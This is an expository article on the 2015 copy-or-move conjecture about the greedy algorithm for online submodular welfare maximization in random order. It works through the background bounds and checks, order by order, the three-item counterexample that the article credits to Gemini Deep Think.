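# The AI disproof of a 2015 conjecture on online submodular welfare, credited to Google DeepMind's Aletheia

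## The problem behind the conjecture: assigning items as they arrive

An online algorithm must make each decision before seeing the rest of its input. In 2015 Nitish Korula, Vahab Mirrokni and Morteza Zadimoghaddam published a conjecture about one of the simplest such algorithms, a greedy rule for handing out items that arrive one at a time in random order. Conjecture 15 of their paper has no settled name, but it can be called the copy-or-move conjecture because it compares putting a copy of an item at the end of the queue with moving the item itself there. In February 2026, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* by Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues disproved it with a three-item counterexample, which the paper credits to an internal advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning mode for its Gemini models. Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, who had helped propose the conjecture,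 wrote up the refutation. Some press coverage, such as The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, credited Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Deep Think, but Google's own announcement, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* by Luong and Mirrokni (2026), credits Gemini and treats Aletheia's work separately.

### Advertisers, slots and diminishing returns

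The practical case behind the theory is web advertising. When someone opens a page, a slot for one advertisement appears. The publisher has to give the slot to an advertiser at once, cannot take it back, and does not know which users will arrive later in the day. In the abstract version, the advertisers are agents and the slots are items.

Each agent has a valuation, a function v that gives a number v(S) for every set S of items the agent might end up with. One can read v(S) as the most the agent would pay for S. *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization* (Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, 2017), the full version of the 2015 paper, makes the two usual assumptions that an empty set is worth nothing and that valuations are monotone, meaning that extra items never lower a set's value.

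The marginal gain of an item j, for an agent who already holds S, is the value that j adds:

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S).

A valuation is submodular if this gain never grows as the bundle grows. Formally, whenever S is contained in T and j lies outside T,

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T).

This is what economists call diminishing returns. Many papers instead use the condition v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all S and T, which *Submodular Welfare Maximization with Budget Constraints in the Random-Order Model* (Klimm and Knaack, 2026) notes is equivalent. The conjecture involves copied items, and by convention a second copy of an item is worth nothing to an agent who already has the first.

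Advertising provides natural examples of monotone submodular valuations. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 for every slot but has a daily budget of $3. The first slot brings in $2, the second $1 and the third nothing. Theorists call the general version of this the AdWords problem. *Online Matching* (Huang, Tang and Wajc, 2024) also describes the "display ads" problem, in which an advertiser pays only for the most valuable slot in its bundle. An advertiser might instead care how many different people see its message, so a slot shown to someone it has already reached adds nothing.

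The welfare of an assignment is the sum of the values agents place on their own bundles. In online submodular welfare maximization, items arrive one by one, every assignment is final, and the goal is to maximize welfare. The algorithm can query any agent's value for any set of items that have already arrived, but not for sets that include items still to come.

The obvious rule, called greedy, gives each arriving item to the agent whose marginal gain from it is largest. It requires no forecast of future items, not even of how many there will be. Korula and colleagues cite its simplicity and the likelihood that people use it in practice as reasons for studying it.

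Theorists judge such a rule by comparing its welfare with the optimum, the highest welfare achievable if every item were known from the start. The competitive ratio is the fraction of the optimum that the rule guarantees on every instance, where an instance consists of the items, the agents and their valuations. A rule with a ratio of 0.5 always achieves at least half the optimum.

That guarantee depends on how the arrival order is chosen. In the adversarial order model, an imagined opponent designs the worst possible instance and arrival order. In the random order model, the opponent still designs the instance, but the n items arrive in random order, with each of the n! orders equally likely, and the rule is judged by its average welfare over those orders. The second model is only slightly easier, because the valuations can be as difficult as before.

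### Two items and two agents

A small example shows how much the order of arrival can matter. Two agents value two items, a and b, as follows.

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.99 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 0.99 |

Agent 1 is happy with either item and gains nothing from a second. Agent 2 wants only item a. The best assignment gives a to agent 2 and b to agent 1, for a welfare of 1.99.

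Suppose a arrives first. Agent 1 would gain 1 from it and agent 2 would gain 0.99, so Greedy gives a to agent 1. When b arrives, neither agent gains from it, because agent 1 needs nothing beyond a and agent 2 has no use for b. Greedy ends with a total value of 1, about 50.3% of the optimum.

If b arrives first, Greedy gives it to agent 1, the only agent who values it. When a arrives, agent 1 would gain nothing more from it, so Greedy gives it to agent 2 for a gain of 0.99 and reaches the full 1.99.

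An opponent who controls the order will send item a first. Under random order, each sequence has probability one half, so Greedy's expected welfare is (1 + 1.99)/2 = 1.495, or about 75% of the optimum. The example uses 0.99 instead of 1 only to break the tie in the wrong direction. As this value approaches 1, Greedy's share of the optimum falls toward one half in the bad order, and its average share over the two orders approaches three quarters.

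### Greedy always gets at least half

The ratio never falls below one half. This result goes back to work by Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey in the 1970s. The short proof below follows *Online Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), which proves the result in a slightly more general setting.

As the items arrive, let W be the welfare Greedy has collected so far. Let H be the welfare of a hybrid assignment, in which each agent keeps the items Greedy has already given it and also receives the remaining items it gets in the optimal assignment. Before the first item arrives, W is 0 and H equals the optimal welfare. After the last item is assigned, no items remain, so H equals W.

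The claim is that W + H never falls. When item j arrives and Greedy earns a marginal gain of g from it, W rises by g. Updating the hybrid moves j from the agent who would receive it in the optimum to the agent Greedy chose.

- Taking j away costs its marginal gain on top of the rest of that agent's hybrid bundle. The rest of the bundle includes everything Greedy has already given the agent, so by submodularity the cost is at most j's marginal gain on top of Greedy's items alone. That is at most g, because Greedy picked the largest marginal gain on offer.
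- Giving j to Greedy's chosen agent cannot lower the value of anything, by monotonicity.

So H drops by at most g while W goes up by g, and their sum never decreases. The sum starts at the optimum and ends at twice Greedy's final welfare, so Greedy's final welfare is at least half the optimum.

In the two-item instance, when item a arrives first, the sum starts at 1.99, rises to 2 and stays there, so the proof has almost no slack. When b arrives first, the sum rises from 1.99 to 2.99 and then to 3.98. The proof doesn't depend on how the order was chosen, so it covers every order, random or adversarial.

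### A hostile order defeats cleverer rules too

The two-item instance shows that Greedy cannot guarantee more than half in adversarial order. In *Online submodular welfare maximization*, Kapralov, Post and Vondrák (2012) proved that, under the standard assumption that NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of 1/2 + δ for any fixed δ > 0, even if it uses randomness and even if the opponent has to fix the order in advance.

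Their proof combines two difficulties, one of which is computational. Max k-cover is the problem of choosing k sets from a given collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover every element from collections in which no ℓ sets cover more than a share of about 1 − e^(−ℓ/k). Kapralov and colleagues turn such collections into assignment problems, where each item stands for a set and an agent values a bundle of items by how much the corresponding sets cover.

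The other difficulty is not knowing the future. The items come in t stages, and at the start there are t identical copies of every agent. After each stage, one randomly chosen copy of each agent drops out, and later items are worth nothing to it. With hindsight, the right policy is to give each stage's items to the copies that are about to leave. In collections that have a perfect cover, this policy fully satisfies every copy. But an online algorithm cannot tell the copies apart, so it cannot favor the ones about to leave.

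The factor of one half comes out of a short calculation. An agent that leaves after stage j has received, on average, at most k·ln(t/(t − j)) items. In the collections without a good cover, that many items are worth at most about

1 − e^(−ln(t/(t − j))) = 1 − (t − j)/t = j/t

of full satisfaction. Those who leave early get almost nothing and those who leave late get nearly everything, and the average over all stages is about one half. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed noticeably more than half would do visibly better on the collections with a perfect cover than is possible on the others. It could then be used as a test for telling the two kinds apart, which is the NP-hard task.

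The theorem still depends on the unproven assumption that NP ≠ RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. RP is the class that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly, with a bounded chance of missing a "yes" and no chance of a false one. Researchers expect the two classes to differ, but proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still open. In November 2026, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that specialists had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but he still called P ≠ NP a conjecture.

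The theorem covers only efficient algorithms. Its proof relies on computational hardness, so Huang and colleagues say the case of unlimited computing power is worth exploring separately. The theorem also concerns submodular valuations in general, and algorithms can do better on narrower problems, even in adversarial order. If every agent wants just one item and likes some items equally and the rest not at all, a randomized rule from 1990 achieves 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. For display ads and AdWords, no algorithm was known to beat one half until 2020, and the best ratios in Huang and colleagues' survey are 0.536 and 0.501, respectively. For the general problem in adversarial order, though, Greedy is as good as an efficient rule can be, so any improvement requires a weaker adversary.

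### What a random order changes

When the items are shuffled, the opponent no longer controls their order. The construction with the departing agents works only if the stages come in sequence. After shuffling, some items from the last stages arrive early, and their values reveal which agents will remain at the end. Korula and colleagues note that the hardness theorem does not exclude a better ratio in random order. Kapralov and colleagues themselves found that Greedy achieves 1 − 1/e in a related model, where each item is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which suggested that a better ratio might be possible in random order too.

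Klimm and Knaack note that this figure, 1 − 1/e of the optimum, is also the most any efficient algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP, even if it sees all the items from the start. Essentially the same limit applies to efficient online algorithms in random order, because anyone with the full list could shuffle it and run the online algorithm. Under assumptions of this kind, Greedy's guarantee in random order must lie between 0.5 and about 0.632, so differences in the second decimal place matter.

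Korula and colleagues explain why Greedy itself does better when the order is random by assigning each item a potential, which is the welfare it would still add if it went to the agent who receives it in the optimum, given what Greedy has handed out so far. (Their full definition includes some extra bookkeeping so that the potentials add up to exactly the optimum at the start.) Each time Greedy assigns an item, it may reduce the potential of that item or of others, but the total reduction is never more than the welfare gained from the assignment. Each item also adds at least as much welfare as its potential when it arrives.

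Now let G be the potential left over at the end, and let β be the total potential that items lose from their own arrival onward. By the first fact, Greedy's welfare is at least the optimum minus G. By the second, it is at least G + β. Adding the two bounds and halving gives

Greedy's welfare ≥ (optimum + β)/2.

Greedy therefore stays near one half only if β is close to zero, meaning that nearly all of the damage falls on items that have not arrived yet. Damage to an item that has already arrived does not lower Greedy's total, because the gain from that item has already been counted.

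The two-item instance fits this closely. When a comes first, giving it to agent 1 reduces b's potential to zero before b arrives, so β is 0. When b comes first, both items go to the same agents as in the optimum, and each uses up its own potential on arrival, so β is 1.99. On average β is half the optimum, so the inequality guarantees a ratio of at least 0.75, just below the actual ratio of 0.751.

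A random order does not make β large on every instance, however. The opponent might still find valuations for which each assignment hurts only the items behind it in the queue, whatever the queue looks like. To see what happens then, go back to W and H and normalize the optimum to 1. Once a fraction t of the items has arrived, W + H is at least 1, so the remaining items, placed as in the optimum, would together add at least 1 − 2W to what Greedy has. The next arrival is a random one of them. Greedy does at least as well on it as the optimum's placement would, and so expected welfare grows at a rate of at least (1 − 2W)/(1 − t). Starting from zero, this yields

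W(t) ≥ t − t²/2.

The bound rises quickly and then flattens. It is 0.375 after half the items, 0.48 after 80%, 0.495 after 90% and 0.5 at the end, so the final tenth of the items adds 0.005. If the bound were tight, Greedy would gain almost nothing from the last few arrivals.

Greedy has nearly half the optimum before the last items arrive, so proving that those items add a non-negligible amount would prove a ratio above one half. This was hard to do. Before 2015, the best known ratio in random order was 1/2 + 1/n, an advantage that vanishes as the number of items n grows. Korula and colleagues then proved that the late items do contribute, and obtained a ratio of 0.5052 for Greedy. The copy-or-move conjecture also concerned late items. It would have set a lower bound on the expected gain from the very last item, and according to the abstract of the 2015 conference version of *Online Submodular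 Welfare Maximization*, proving it would have given a ratio of at least 0.567.

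## The 2015 conjecture: copying an item against moving it

The curve t − t²/2 has slope 1 − t, which falls to zero at the end of the queue. A proof of a ratio above one half has to rule out instances on which Greedy follows this curve to the end.

### How the 2015 paper got past one half

Korula and colleagues did this with the potentials described above, a method they call gain linearizing.

Set the optimum to 1. For the i-th arrival, let wᵢ be Greedy's expected gain. Let aᵢ be the expected loss of potential among the items still to come when Greedy assigns it, and bᵢ the expected loss among the items that have already arrived, including the i-th itself. An assignment never destroys more potential than the welfare it brings, so

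wᵢ ≥ aᵢ + bᵢ.

Greedy also gains at least as much from an item as the potential that the item still has on arrival. A random item starts with an average potential of 1/n. The damage aⱼ from step j spreads evenly over the n − j items behind it, because each of them is equally likely to take any later position. This gives

wᵢ ≥ 1/n − Σ aⱼ/(n − j), summing over all j < i.

Every instance produces numbers that satisfy these inequalities, so Greedy always achieves at least the smallest total w₁ + … + wₙ that they permit. Finding that total is a linear program, a problem of minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Theorists call this program factor-revealing because its minimum is a ratio that Greedy is guaranteed to achieve.

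On their own, these constraints guarantee a total expected gain of only 1/2. With four items, for example, expected gains of 1/4, 1/6, 1/12 and 0 add up to exactly 1/2 and satisfy the constraints, provided that each gain comes with an equal loss of potential among later items. Korula and colleagues needed a further constraint to exclude patterns like this.

They found a fairly strong one for valuations that they call second-order supermodular. Suppose an agent holds a set A and then receives more items S. By submodularity, the marginal gain of some other item e can only fall. In a second-order supermodular valuation, the size of this fall never grows as A grows. An advertiser who pays for each new person reached has such a valuation, because S lowers the value of e only by the value of the people whom S and e both reach but A misses, and a larger A misses fewer people. The display ads problem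 also fits, but budgets can break the condition. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per slot and has $2 to spend. Receiving its first slot leaves the value of the next at $1, but receiving its second lowers the value of the next from $1 to zero.

For this class, the argument assumes that the simple curve is exact, so that an item arriving at time t adds welfare at a rate of 1 − t and reduces the potential of later items at the same rate. The second half of the items takes a share (1/2)/(1 − t) of that loss, so it loses potential at a constant rate of 1/2. By the time half the items have arrived, the second half has lost potential equal to 1/4 of the optimum. A similar calculation shows that items in the first half have reduced one another's potential by 1/8.

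Under random order the two halves are interchangeable, so some assignment of the second half must also destroy 1/4 of potential in the first. Greedy has already destroyed 1/8 there, which leaves at least 1/8 for the second half to destroy. Second-order supermodularity ensures that a random part of the second half can destroy its proportional share of this, and an assignment always brings at least as much welfare as the potential it destroys. The last tenth of all items makes up a fifth of the second half, so it can bring in 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025, five times the 0.005 that the simple curve guarantees.

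There is one way out for a hostile instance. Greedy's own assignments in the second half may already have used up the potential in the first half. But this is damage to items that have already arrived, the quantity β from before, and it pushes Greedy's ratio up to at least (1 + β)/2. Korula and colleagues put the two cases together and found that the ratio is at least the larger of

1/2 + β/2 and 0.5312 − β.

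The 0.5312 comes from following the simple curve for about three quarters of the items and then a constant rate of 1/4. The two expressions are equal when β is about 0.0208, where both give 0.5104, the guarantee for second-order supermodular valuations.

For general submodular valuations, a single random item might eliminate the combined gains of many others, so the proportional-share step fails. Korula and colleagues instead imagined that some items arrive several times. They split the real sequence into its first half F, third quarter T and last quarter L, then considered the longer sequence F, T, L, T, L, T, with a different assignment for each repetition. They found a lower bound X on the welfare that everything after F adds. W(T) and W(L) denote Greedy's expected gains from T and L in the real sequence.

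- The two copies of L add at most 2W(L). Greedy assigns the first copy, and by submodularity a later copy cannot add more. The three copies of T must therefore be worth at least X − 2W(L) on top of F.
- T and L are both random quarters of the items, so three copies of L could also add X − 2W(L) on top of F.
- Once Greedy has really assigned T and L, three more copies of L could still add X − 2W(L) − W(T) − W(L). None of these copies can add more than W(L), so W(L) ≥ (X − W(T))/6.

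In the worst case of the linear program, X is 5/16 and W(T) is 3/32, so W(L) is at least 7/192. The simple curve guarantees 6/192 from the last quarter. The improvement is therefore 1/192, which brings the ratio to 97/192, or about 0.5052.

Proving this gain of half a percentage point took many pages of calculation, and Buchbinder and colleagues complained that the length made it hard to see why the proof works or how to improve it. A single, simple inequality about late items would have been far more useful, and the copy-or-move conjecture was a candidate.

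### The Move and Copy sequences

The conjecture also involves hypothetical repeat arrivals, but with only one copy added at a time. The definitions here follow Woodruff and colleagues, who restate the conjecture before refuting it. Let π = (π₁, …, πₙ) be an arrival order and i a position in it.

- The Move sequence takes πᵢ out of its place and puts it at the end: (π₁, …, πᵢ₋₁, πᵢ₊₁, …, πₙ, πᵢ).
- The Copy sequence leaves πᵢ in its place and puts a second copy at the end: (π₁, …, πₙ, πᵢ).

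If the order is (1, 2, 3) and i = 1, Move gives (2, 3, 1) and Copy gives (1, 2, 3, 1). Write MG(k, σ) for the marginal gain that Greedy obtains from the k-th arrival in a sequence σ. Conjecture 15 is that, for every instance,

E[ Σ MG(n + 1, Copy(π, i)) ] ≤ E[ Σ MG(n, Move(π, i)) ],

where each sum runs over i from 1 to n and E denotes the average over all n! orders π. In words, if one tries every item in turn and averages over all orders, the copies at the end bring in no more than the moved items do.

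Both sides have a simpler form. Moving an item to the end of a uniformly random order produces another uniformly random order, so each term on the right has the same average, namely the expected gain from the last item. The right side is therefore n·wₙ. (Here wₙ is an ordinary value, with no need to set the optimum to 1.) On the left, Greedy first assigns all n items as usual and only then receives the copy. What the copy brings in is the residual of the item: the largest marginal gain that any agent would still have from a second one. The conjecture thus becomes

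expected total residual ≤ n·wₙ.

The residuals also limit how much welfare Greedy can have missed. Suppose that, after Greedy has finished, a copy of every item arrived and went to the agent who holds that item in the optimal assignment. Each agent would then hold at least its optimal bundle, so total welfare would be at least the optimum. By submodularity, the copies together add at most the sum of what each would add alone. The total residual is therefore at least Greedy's shortfall from the optimum, whatever order the items arrive in.

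If Greedy finished with only about half the optimum, the residuals would sum to at least the other half. Under the conjecture, the last item would then have to add about 1/(2n) of the optimum on average, whereas the simple curve allows that gain to shrink to zero.

The two-item instance shows the definitions at work. Agent 1 is content with either item, and agent 2 wants only a, at 0.99.

| Arrival order | Second copy of a | Second copy of b | a moved to the end | b moved to the end |
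|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

When a comes first, it goes to agent 1, and a copy of a would add 0.99 by going to agent 2. When b comes first, both items go to the right agents, and a copy of either would add nothing. The left side of the conjecture is therefore (0.99 + 0)/2 = 0.495. On the right, moving a to the end always puts b first, so a adds 0.99, while moving b to the end always puts a first, so b adds nothing. The right side is therefore 0.99, twice the left. The left side also equals Greedy's expected shortfall in this instance, 1.99 − 1.495.

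### Why it looked plausible

Because of diminishing returns, the moved item seems likely to add more value than the copy. When the moved item arrives at the end of the Move sequence, the agents hold only the other n − 1 items. At the end of the Copy sequence they hold all n, and the agent with the original gains nothing from a duplicate. If the other items went to the same agents in both sequences, every agent would hold at least as much under Copy as under Move, and the inequality would follow from submodularity for every item in every order.

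The trouble is that taking an item out of the queue can change where Greedy sends the items after it.

The conjecture holds when there are only two items, so any counterexample needs at least three. If the chosen item is already last, moving it changes nothing, and a second copy never adds more value than the first. Suppose instead that the chosen item comes first and goes to agent 1. Without it, agent 1's marginal gain from the other item would be at least as high, and every other agent's would be the same. If Greedy breaks ties in a fixed way, the other item therefore goes either to the same agent as before or to agent 1. Either way, no agent except agent 1 holds more under Move than under Copy, and agent 1 gains nothing from a duplicate. The moved item therefore adds at least as much value as the copy would.

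With three items, the change can pass from one item to the next. Let the items be p, q and r.

- Agent 1 values p or q at 4, but having both is worth no more than having one. Item r always adds 2.
- Agent 2 values p at 1, q at 3 and r at 4. Items p and q together are worth 4, and r makes both of them redundant, so no bundle is worth more than 4.

Suppose the order is p, q, r, followed by a second copy of p. Greedy gives p to agent 1. Item q would then add nothing for agent 1, so it goes to agent 2. Item r would add 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, so agent 1 gets it. The copy of p is now worth 1 to agent 2.

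Moving p to the end instead gives the order q, r, p. Agent 1 now takes q, since 4 is greater than 3, and agent 2 takes r, since 4 is greater than 2. When p arrives, agent 1 already has q and agent 2 already has r, so p adds 0, whereas the copy added 1.

This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which compares averages. In this instance the residuals add up to 2 in each of the six orders, so the left side is 2. The last item brings in 2 in the order p, q, r, 3 in the order q, p, r, and nothing in the other four. The right side is therefore 3 × 5/6 = 2.5, and the inequality holds. But a proof could not have checked the inequality one item and one order at a time. It would have had to show that other cases always outweigh ones like this, and diminishing returns alone give no reason to expect that.

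By 2018, a closely related problem gave reason to doubt the conjecture. Buchbinder and colleagues study a setting where each arrival is a menu of options. Greedy picks one option from each menu, and a single submodular function determines the value of the whole selection. Assigning items is the special case in which the options are agents and the total value is a sum of separate values, one for each agent. Their paper includes an instance with three menus and an optimum of 12, in which Greedy gains 4, then 2, then 1, whatever the order. The last menu always adds 1, so the counterpart of the right side is 3 × 1 = 3. Greedy's total of 7 is 5 short of the optimum, so by the shortfall argument above, the second copies would add at least 5.

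The natural extension of the conjecture to menus is therefore false. That instance did not disprove the original conjecture, because its value does not split into a separate value for each agent, so any proof of the original would have had to rely on the value splitting this way.

### What it would have implied

If true, the conjecture would have given a ratio of 0.567. That is 0.067 above one half, about thirteen times the improvement of 0.0052 that Korula and colleagues could prove. They call the conjecture "natural" in their 2015 abstract but don't derive the 0.567 figure there, and Woodruff and colleagues repeat the figure without deriving it. The working below is independent of both papers and leads to a larger number.

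Set the optimum to 1 again, and let Wᵢ be Greedy's expected welfare after i items. We also need the fact that expected gains never increase along the queue, i.e. wᵢ₊₁ ≤ wᵢ. To see this, swap the items in positions i and i + 1. An item moved one place later faces agents who hold everything they would have held before, and perhaps one more item, so by submodularity its gain is no larger. Both orders are equally likely because the queue is random.

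Applying the conjecture just once, to the full queue, already gives more than 0.567. Let s = 1 − Wₙ be Greedy's expected shortfall. The total residual is at least s, so the conjecture gives n·wₙ ≥ s. Since no earlier item brings in less on average than the last one, welfare grows at a rate of at least s throughout. Now follow the simple curve until its slope, 1 − t, has fallen to s, and use the constant rate s for the remaining fraction s of the items. For large n this gives

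Wₙ ≥ (1/2 − s²/2) + s² = 1/2 + s²/2.

Substituting s = 1 − Wₙ and solving the quadratic gives Wₙ ≥ 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

The conjecture is supposed to hold for every instance, though, so one can also apply it to the beginning of the queue. After i items have arrived, each of the n items has a best marginal gain that it would bring if added at that moment. For an item that has already arrived, this is the gain from a second copy. By the same shortfall argument, the gains from the i items that have arrived and the n − i still to come sum to at least 1 − Wᵢ in expectation.

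- The n − i items still to come contribute (n − i)·wᵢ₊₁ in expectation, because the next arrival is a random one of them and Greedy will obtain exactly its best marginal gain.
- The i items that have arrived contribute their residuals. Whichever items these are, they came in random order, so they form a smaller instance of the same problem. The conjecture caps their expected total residual at i·wᵢ.

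Together,

1 − Wᵢ ≤ (n − i)·wᵢ₊₁ + i·wᵢ ≤ n·wᵢ,

where the last step uses wᵢ₊₁ ≤ wᵢ. (After the final item, when i = n, there are no items still to come and that term is zero.) Each item would thus bring in at least 1/n of whatever shortfall remains after it. Because wᵢ = Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁, rearranging gives

1 − Wᵢ ≤ (1 − Wᵢ₋₁)/(1 + 1/n).

The shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by this factor n times, so

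Wₙ ≥ 1 − (1 + 1/n)⁻ⁿ.

This bound is 0.578 for three items and 0.614 for ten, and it tends to 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as n grows. One can pad a small instance with items that nobody values. Buchbinder and colleagues, who use such padding for another purpose, note that it changes neither the optimum nor the distribution of Greedy's result. So if the conjecture holds for every instance, including the padded ones, Greedy's ratio is at least 1 − 1/e on every instance.

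That would have made Greedy's ratio in random order exactly 1 − 1/e, because 1 − 1/e is also the upper limit for efficient algorithms. Korula and colleagues cite a version of this limit that doesn't depend on whether P equals NP and applies to every algorithm that, like Greedy, makes fewer than exponentially many queries to the valuations. Greedy is a simple rule that never looks ahead, yet it would have matched the best efficient algorithms that do. In the full version of their paper, Korula and colleagues list as an open problem whether Greedy reaches this ratio.

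## The counterexample, checked step by step

A single instance where the inequality fails refutes the conjecture. Woodruff and colleagues give one with three items and two agents. Three items can arrive in only six orders, so a reader can check the whole counterexample by hand.

### The instance

The items are e, x₁ and x₂, and the agents value them as follows.

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
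| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| e | 10.1 | 10 |
| x₁ | 10.1 | 7 |
| x₂ | 10.1 | 11 |
| e and x₁ | 15.2 | 17 |
| e and x₂ | 20.2 | 16 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 20.2 | 16 |
| all three | 25.3 | 21 |

Before bonuses, Agent 1 values any single item at 10, e and x₁ together at 15, each of the other pairs at 20, and all three items at 25. Agent 1 also gets a bonus of ε = 0.1 for each item in the bundle. Agent 2 gets no bonus.

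An advertising example, which is not in the paper, gives the numbers a simple interpretation. Suppose the items are advertising slots and the agents are advertisers. Each advertiser counts how many of its own potential customers, in thousands, would see at least one of its slots. The two advertisers have different customers, so the slots' audiences overlap differently for each.

| Slots the customers would see | Agent 1's customers | Agent 2's customers |
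|---|---|---|
| only e | 5.1 | 5 |
| only x₁ | 5.1 | 5 |
| only x₂ | 10.1 | 4 |
| e and x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| e and x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 2 |

These groups reproduce every value in the first table. For example, x₂ is worth 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 to agent 2. If agent 2 already has x₁, it has reached 2 of those 11, so x₂ adds only 9.

The counterexample depends on the items overlapping differently for the two agents. For agent 1, e and x₁ partly overlap, and x₂ is independent of both. For agent 2, x₂ overlaps with both e and x₁, which don't overlap with each other.

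### Are the valuations legitimate?

The conjecture concerns only monotone submodular valuations, so the instance is a counterexample only if both agents have them. In the advertising reading, the valuations are monotone because an extra slot never makes an advertiser lose people it has already reached. They are submodular because the more people an advertiser has reached, the fewer new ones an extra slot can add. Theorists call such valuations weighted coverage functions.

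Woodruff and colleagues check the two properties directly by listing marginal gains. Greedy's decisions also depend on these gains. Each entry in the next table is the value the item in the first column would add for an agent who already holds the items named at the top of the column.

| Item | Agent | Nothing | e | x₁ | x₂ | Both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 10.1 | – | 5.1 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
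| e | 2 | 10 | – | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 10.1 | 5.1 | – | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| x₁ | 2 | 7 | 7 | – | 5 | 5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | – | 10.1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 11 | 6 | 9 | – | 4 |

No entry is negative, so both valuations are monotone. They are also submodular, because every comparison that three items allow holds in each row. The gain on top of one other item never exceeds the gain on top of nothing, and the gain on top of both others never exceeds the gain on top of either one alone.

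Both valuations are coverage functions, so they belong to the second-order supermodular class, for which Korula and colleagues proved the ratio of 0.5104. *Beating One Half for Online Bipartite Matching with Reusable Resources* (Bei, Tang and Wu, 2026) has since raised the guarantee for that class to (5 − 2√3)/3, or about 0.5120. The paper is mainly about resources that become available again after use, but its analysis also applies to Greedy with items in random order.

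The counterexample lies inside this better-behaved class, so the natural repair of restricting the conjecture to the class fails too. The instance does not settle narrower problems such as display ads, since neither agent here values only its best slot.

### Greedy on the six orders

Start with the order e, x₁, x₂.

- Item e is worth 10.1 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, so agent 1 gets it.
- Item x₁ would now add only 5.1 for agent 1, because e has already reached many of the same people. It would add 7 for agent 2, so agent 2 gets it.
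- Item x₂ would add 10.1 for agent 1. For agent 2 it would add 9, because of the overlap with x₁, so agent 1 gets it.

Agent 1 ends up with e and x₂, and agent 2 with x₁. Each item's residual is the value a second copy would add for the agent without the original. The bonus counts distinct items, so a duplicate doesn't add a second bonus. A copy of e would add 10 for agent 2, a copy of x₁ would add 5.1 for agent 1, and a copy of x₂ would add 9 for agent 2. The total residual is 24.1.

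Swapping the first two items gives the order x₁, e, x₂. Agent 1 takes x₁, by 10.1 to 7. Agent 2 takes e, by 10 to 5.1, and agent 1 takes x₂, by 10.1 to 6. The residuals are 5.1 for e, 7 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, which add up to 18.1.

In the other four orders, x₂ arrives first or second. Agent 2 still has nothing then, so it takes x₂ by 11 to 10.1. Agent 1 takes both e and x₁, the later of them by 5.1 to 5. All four orders therefore end in the same assignment and leave the same residuals.

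| Arrival order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Copy of e | Copy of x₁ | Copy of x₂ | Total residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, x₁, x₂ | e, x₂ | x₁ | 10 | 5.1 | 9 | 24.1 |
| e, x₂, x₁ | e, x₁ | x₂ | 5 | 5 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| x₁, e, x₂ | x₁, x₂ | e | 5.1 | 7 | 6 | 18.1 |
| x₁, x₂, e | e, x₁ | x₂ | 5 | 5 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| x₂, e, x₁ | e, x₁ | x₂ | 5 | 5 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| x₂, x₁, e | e, x₁ | x₂ | 5 | 5 | 10.1 | 20.1 |

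The six totals add up to 122.6. The left side of the conjecture is their average, 122.6/6, or about 20.43.

The right side is the sum, over the three items, of what each adds on average when it arrives last.

- When e is last, agent 1 already has x₁ and agent 2 already has x₂, whichever of those two came first. Item e adds 5.1.
- When x₁ is last, agent 1 has e and agent 2 has x₂, again in both possible orders. Item x₁ adds 5.1.
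- When x₂ is last, the assignment of e and x₁ does depend on which came first. Either way x₂ goes to agent 1 and adds 10.1.

The right side is therefore 5.1 + 5.1 + 10.1 = 20.3, or 121.8/6. The conjecture requires the left side to be no larger than the right, but it is larger by 0.8/6 (about 0.13, or roughly 0.7%), so the conjecture is false. All these figures match the ones Woodruff and colleagues report.

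### One order accounts for the violation

The published calculation stops there. It establishes that the inequality fails without explaining why, and the working from here on goes beyond the paper.

The two sides can be compared order by order. Moving an item to the end leaves the other two in their original sequence, and in this instance that sequence doesn't affect how much the moved item adds. When placed last, e always adds 5.1, x₁ adds 5.1 and x₂ adds 10.1. These three gains total 20.3 for each of the six orders.

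The copies bring in 3.8 more than 20.3 in the order e, x₁, x₂, 2.2 less in the order x₁, e, x₂, and 0.2 less in each of the other four orders. The shortfalls total 3.0, so the violation is 3.8 − 3.0 = 0.8.

Within the order e, x₁, x₂, the excess comes from item e, whose copy adds 10. If e itself moves to the end instead, it adds only 5.1. The reason is that taking e out of the front of the queue makes the other two items trade places:

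- With e at the front, agent 1 has less use for x₁, so x₁ goes to agent 2. That lowers the value of x₂ to agent 2 from 11 to 9, which is just enough to send x₂ to agent 1. Agent 2 finishes with x₁ alone, which has no overlap with e, and so a copy of e is worth its full 10.
- Without e at the front, x₁ goes to agent 1 and x₂ goes to agent 2. When e finally arrives, each agent already holds the item that overlaps with it. Half of what e offers is redundant to agent 1, and half is redundant to agent 2.

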